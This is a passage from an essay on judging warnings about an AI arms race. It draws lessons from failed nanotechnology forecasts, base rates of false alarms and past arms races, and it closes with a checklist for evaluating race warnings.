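These numbers are only illustrative, and the right ratio depends on how much confidence the forecaster expressed. A reliable forecaster who says "almost certainly", meaning 95 per cent, should be wrong one time in twenty. If unreliable forecasters are wrong 60 per cent of the time, they are wrong twelve times as often. With that ratio, CRN's chance of being reliable falls from one in two to one in thirteen. Gubrud's forecast has not been settled, so it does not count against him yet.

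Applying the penalty again for each forecaster who missed would be a mistake, because CRN, Kurzweil and Wang were all forecasting Drexler's machines. Their failures are closer to a single shared mistake than to three independent ones. Three independent failures, each three times as likely from unreliable forecasters as from reliable ones, would reduce even odds that the forecasters are reliable to one chance in 28.

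Garfinkel applies this kind of reasoning to one person in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel treats this failed forecast as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky's later near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. He admits that he picked examples that make Yudkowsky look bad, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time.

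One commenter replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that readers should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but keep taking his ideas seriously. Another objected that the probabilities matter when people choose what to fund. Preventing extinction by a pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, but in half of them if the figure is 50 per cent. The probabilities also matter to a government deciding how much danger to accept in order to stay ahead, so although originality is a good reason to read a race warning, it is a poor reason to trust the probabilities in it.

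Many of the people now warning about an AI race had nothing to do with nanotechnology. Aschenbrenner, for example, was a small child when CRN published its first forecast dates. The failed nanotechnology forecasts count against him only if he is using the same methods.

One of those methods was to extend a trend line. Yudkowsky cited a graph of the smallest thing people could manipulate, on which the trend reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He then guessed an earlier date because microscopes could already manipulate single atoms. But the scale at which people could work was weak evidence of how close they were to a machine that could build things. Trend lines for AI are better in this respect because they measure what working systems can do. But the length of a software task that AI can finish is also weak evidence of whether its owner could win a war.

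### What the evidence about AI adds

A forecaster's record matters most when there is little other evidence. In 2003 a government could not test an assembler, so it had to decide how far to trust CRN. Anyone can test an AI system, so forecasters' records matter less in judging warnings about an AI race.

A reader might start with even odds that AI able to do nearly all AI research will arrive within ten years, then cut the odds to one to three because of the nanotechnology failures. That cut is larger than the example above justifies, since unreliable forecasters are sometimes right. The reader then considers AI's working products, its paying customers and the share of AI research it already does. If this evidence is twelve times as likely when such AI is close as when it is not, the odds rise to twelve to three, a probability of 80 per cent. Twelve is a guess, but the failed forecasts would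 outweigh the evidence only if the right number were below three.

There is no comparable evidence for the claim about war. Export controls, spying and talk of beating China are about as likely in a rivalry that ends in lost sales as in one that ends in fighting, so they are very weak evidence for it. Signs that a government was preparing to attack a rival's data centres would be much stronger evidence, as would a case in which a few months' lead in AI gave one army a clear advantage.

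### When "if" turns into "then"

While CRN was still publishing, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then* (2007) that such warnings were badly constructed. He described arguments that start with a remote possibility, begin treating it as fact without anyone having checked it, and end by demanding action now. One of his examples came from CRN, which argued that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, then people must prepare for an age of global abundance.

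Nordmann thought the debate over molecular manufacturing did real harm, because people can worry about only so many things. It drew attention away from new nanoscale materials, which he thought could matter as much as plastics had. He also complained that enthusiasts confused what the laws of physics allow with what people can build. He contrasted this debate with the one over global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

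The criticism fits CRN well, because CRN's own timeline went from "might" to "almost certainly" within ten years, with no working device at any point. It fits Gubrud less well, because he was open about how far off assemblers were.

But Nordmann used the same argument against AI. In 2006 Bostrom had written that people who picture 2050 without human-level AI are making a big assumption and should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this request, which looks modest twenty years later, to the creationist tactic of demanding that biologists prove their theories beyond doubt.

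Nordmann also objected to a projection about brain implants. Paralysed patients had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and according to the minutes of a workshop, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no trend toward that speed. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that turned a patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. The projected date was too early, but Nordmann was right that such devices would not simply read thoughts, since the Stanford implant picks up the brain's signals for moving the mouth.

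A reader who followed Nordmann in 2007 would have rightly ignored CRN's dates but would also have made the mistake of ignoring AI. Most speculative technologies arrive late or never, so rejecting them all is usually correct, but it fails in the few cases that matter most. The usual reply to Nordmann is that a small chance of a very large disaster can deserve more attention than a certain but minor problem. That is sound if somebody states the chance. Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, similarly accepts speculation about future technologies but wants people who speculate to make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on. He would not call such speculation applied ethics.

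Nordmann suggested recognising reasonable extrapolations by checking whether the vision underlies research that somebody is already funding. Superintelligence passes that test in 2026, while assemblers hardly ever did. But a vision passes this test late, when it may no longer be possible to set up controls as early as Gubrud wanted.

Checking the "if" sooner is difficult. Jones reports in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann backed Altmann's call for a scientific academy to say whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The National Research Council's committee examined that question in 2006 and could not settle it.

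### What should AI be compared with?

Sceptics tend to compare AI with nanotechnology, while people who fear a race tend to compare it with nuclear weapons. Each comparison helps answer only part of the question.

| Technology | Did it arrive? | Did states race for it? | Did the racers go to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships, from 1906 | Yes | Yes, Britain and Germany | Yes, in 1914, though historians dispute how much the race contributed |
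| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Yes | Yes, the United States and the Soviet Union | Not directly |
| Biological weapons, after the 1972 ban | Yes | Mainly the Soviet Union, in secret | No |
| Assemblers | No | No | No race to judge by |
| AI, by December 2026 | Capable AI yes, superintelligence no | Companies yes, states disputed | No |

Nanotechnology is a useful comparison for judging whether a promised technology will arrive, but it provides no evidence about whether races lead to war. The table has two clear cases on that second question, and they support different answers.

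Even the nuclear case may not fit the idea that each superpower built weapons in reaction to the other. An article in War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies that examined this idea and raised the concern that it had badly distorted American arms policy. If governments build weapons largely for reasons of their own, a rival's restraint may slow them less than race models assume.

More formal counts of past cases still depend on which cases are chosen. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried many comparison classes and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The low estimates came from comparing AI to natural threats such as asteroids, and the high ones from looking at what happened to other large animals after humans arrived.

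One of his methods uses past inventions that might reasonably have frightened people at the time. If *n* of them have come and gone without causing extinction, he estimates the chance for the next one as

1 / (2*n* + 2)

Ten harmless inventions give an estimate of 4.5 per cent, and a hundred give 0.5 per cent. The estimate therefore changes ninefold depending on whether someone counts broad categories, such as explosives, or every new device within them. The count is also biased, because if any of these inventions had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it. This bias is weaker for arms races, since most wars leave survivors who can record them.

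Some of the figures in such comparisons are little better than guesses. Freitas-Groff includes a Global Challenges Foundation estimate that nanotechnology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending civilisation for good. The median answer in the 2008 Oxford survey was a 5 per cent chance of extinction by nanotechnology weapons before 2100, which averages out to more than 500 times that yearly risk.

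### Which alarms do people remember?

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) presents fear of AI as the latest in a series of predicted catastrophes that includes nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. Civilisation has survived so far, but the list mixes baseless alarms with dangers that people acted to reduce. *Aren’t people always panicking and overreacting to things?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), a reply from people who warn about AI, gives the example of the ozone layer, which chlorofluorocarbons were destroying until governments banned them by treaty.

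A warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a strong enough argument for a danger will probably change what people do, and so prevent it. This does not explain why the nanotechnology forecasts failed, because governments adopted almost none of the proposed remedies and the machines still did not arrive.

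Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless. They agreed with the critics in only four, including saccharin and the 1976 American swine flu scare. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study had called some risks real when nobody had shown any harm, which would make it undercount false alarms.

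Even without that problem, we could not use four out of 88 as the chance that a new warning is false, because most of the cases came from a few critics of regulation who were not trying to collect a fair sample. The study also counted only alarms that led to regulation, so CRN's forecasts would not have qualified however wrong they were.

People forget confident dismissals too. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, said of the atomic bomb project, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. His experience with chemical explosives misled him about a bomb that worked on a different principle.

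### False alarms and missed ones

The nanotechnology warnings did governments very little harm, because governments mostly ignored them. They may have done more harm elsewhere, since fear of nanowar was one reason Yudkowsky wanted to hurry AI. A false warning about an arms race can also do more damage than most false alarms, because it can start the race.

Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, argue that mistaken fears about other countries' technology have led the United States to rush weapons it did not necessarily need. In 1960, for example, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to 25 Soviet launchers at most, and the United States was in the lead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the next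 six years. Belfield and Ruhl call a buildup that does not suit the dangers a state faces "suboptimal arming", a term they borrow from the political scientist Charles Glaser.

A simple calculation shows when racing makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that a rival really is racing for a decisive lead. If it is, racing back lowers the chance of disaster by *b*. If it is not, racing provokes it and raises the chance of disaster by *r*. Racing makes the world safer only when

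*pb* > (1 − *p*)*r*

Suppose *b* is 20 percentage points and *r* is 5. If *p* is 10 per cent, racing removes 2 points of risk and adds 4.5. Racing reduces overall risk only when *p* is above 20 per cent.

Other responses, such as outside evaluators, a hotline or an agreement to share information about large data centres, need much less certainty because they would do little harm if the rival turned out not to be racing. A government can therefore respond to a weak warning by watching more closely, and wait for better evidence before it builds.

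### Lessons other people have drawn

Some writers have drawn lessons for AI from nanotechnology, though mostly from the mainstream kind. Andrew Maynard and Dudley wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that nanotechnology succeeded because its leaders consulted widely and early. Environmental groups had protested, and extremists had bombed researchers. Officials worked out standards with critics, teachers, companies and members of the public. Maynard and Dudley thought AI policy was relying too heavily on company bosses and technical experts.

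Maynard helped lead this work, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge of it. The consultation's effect is also hard to measure, because chips and drug-delivery particles had eager customers anyway. Consultation may help the public trust a product, but governments cannot use it to find out what other governments are building. It might still help with arms races indirectly, because people who have had a say in a technology may be more likely to notice missing controls.

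The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* is more useful for judging forecasts. It argues that the public was wrong to picture nanotechnology as tiny machines placing atoms, but that the science did well anyway. Quantum dots went into televisions and lipid particles into vaccines, and companies quietly stopped using the word "nano". The author's university department of nanotechnology is now a department of metallurgical and materials engineering. Long-term public funding also gave researchers time to continue the science after the hype faded.

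The essay predicts that AI will have a harder time than nanotechnology did if the public's picture of it turns out to be wrong. The promise of a thinking machine is in the field's name, and the chatbot that makes the promise believable is also the product. Much more private money also depends on AI, so a loss of faith could cause a sudden crash. The essay relies too much on Smalley's argument about fingers, but it is right in its main point that a technology can be valuable without turning out the way people imagined.

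Even when a technology succeeds, the part of the forecast that fails may be the part that made a race dangerous. Companies make money from quantum dots, but no country can use them to rapidly multiply its forces. AI could likewise transform offices and laboratories without giving one state a decisive lead over another.

### Checks for any race warning

These checks would have exposed the weak points in CRN's warnings by 2003, and they work for AI as well:

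- Find out whether anyone has a working version, however poor, and whether the trend on the graph measures progress towards the dangerous version.
- Get a date and a probability, and write down what would show that the forecast was wrong.
- Trace the warnings back to their sources. Ten people relying on one design are not ten independent witnesses.
- Name the rival, and look for evidence of what its government wants as well as what its companies sell.
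- Compare the likely lead with the time the leader would need to turn it into military power, and with the time the rival would need to catch up.
- Work out what the proposed response would do if the warning were false.
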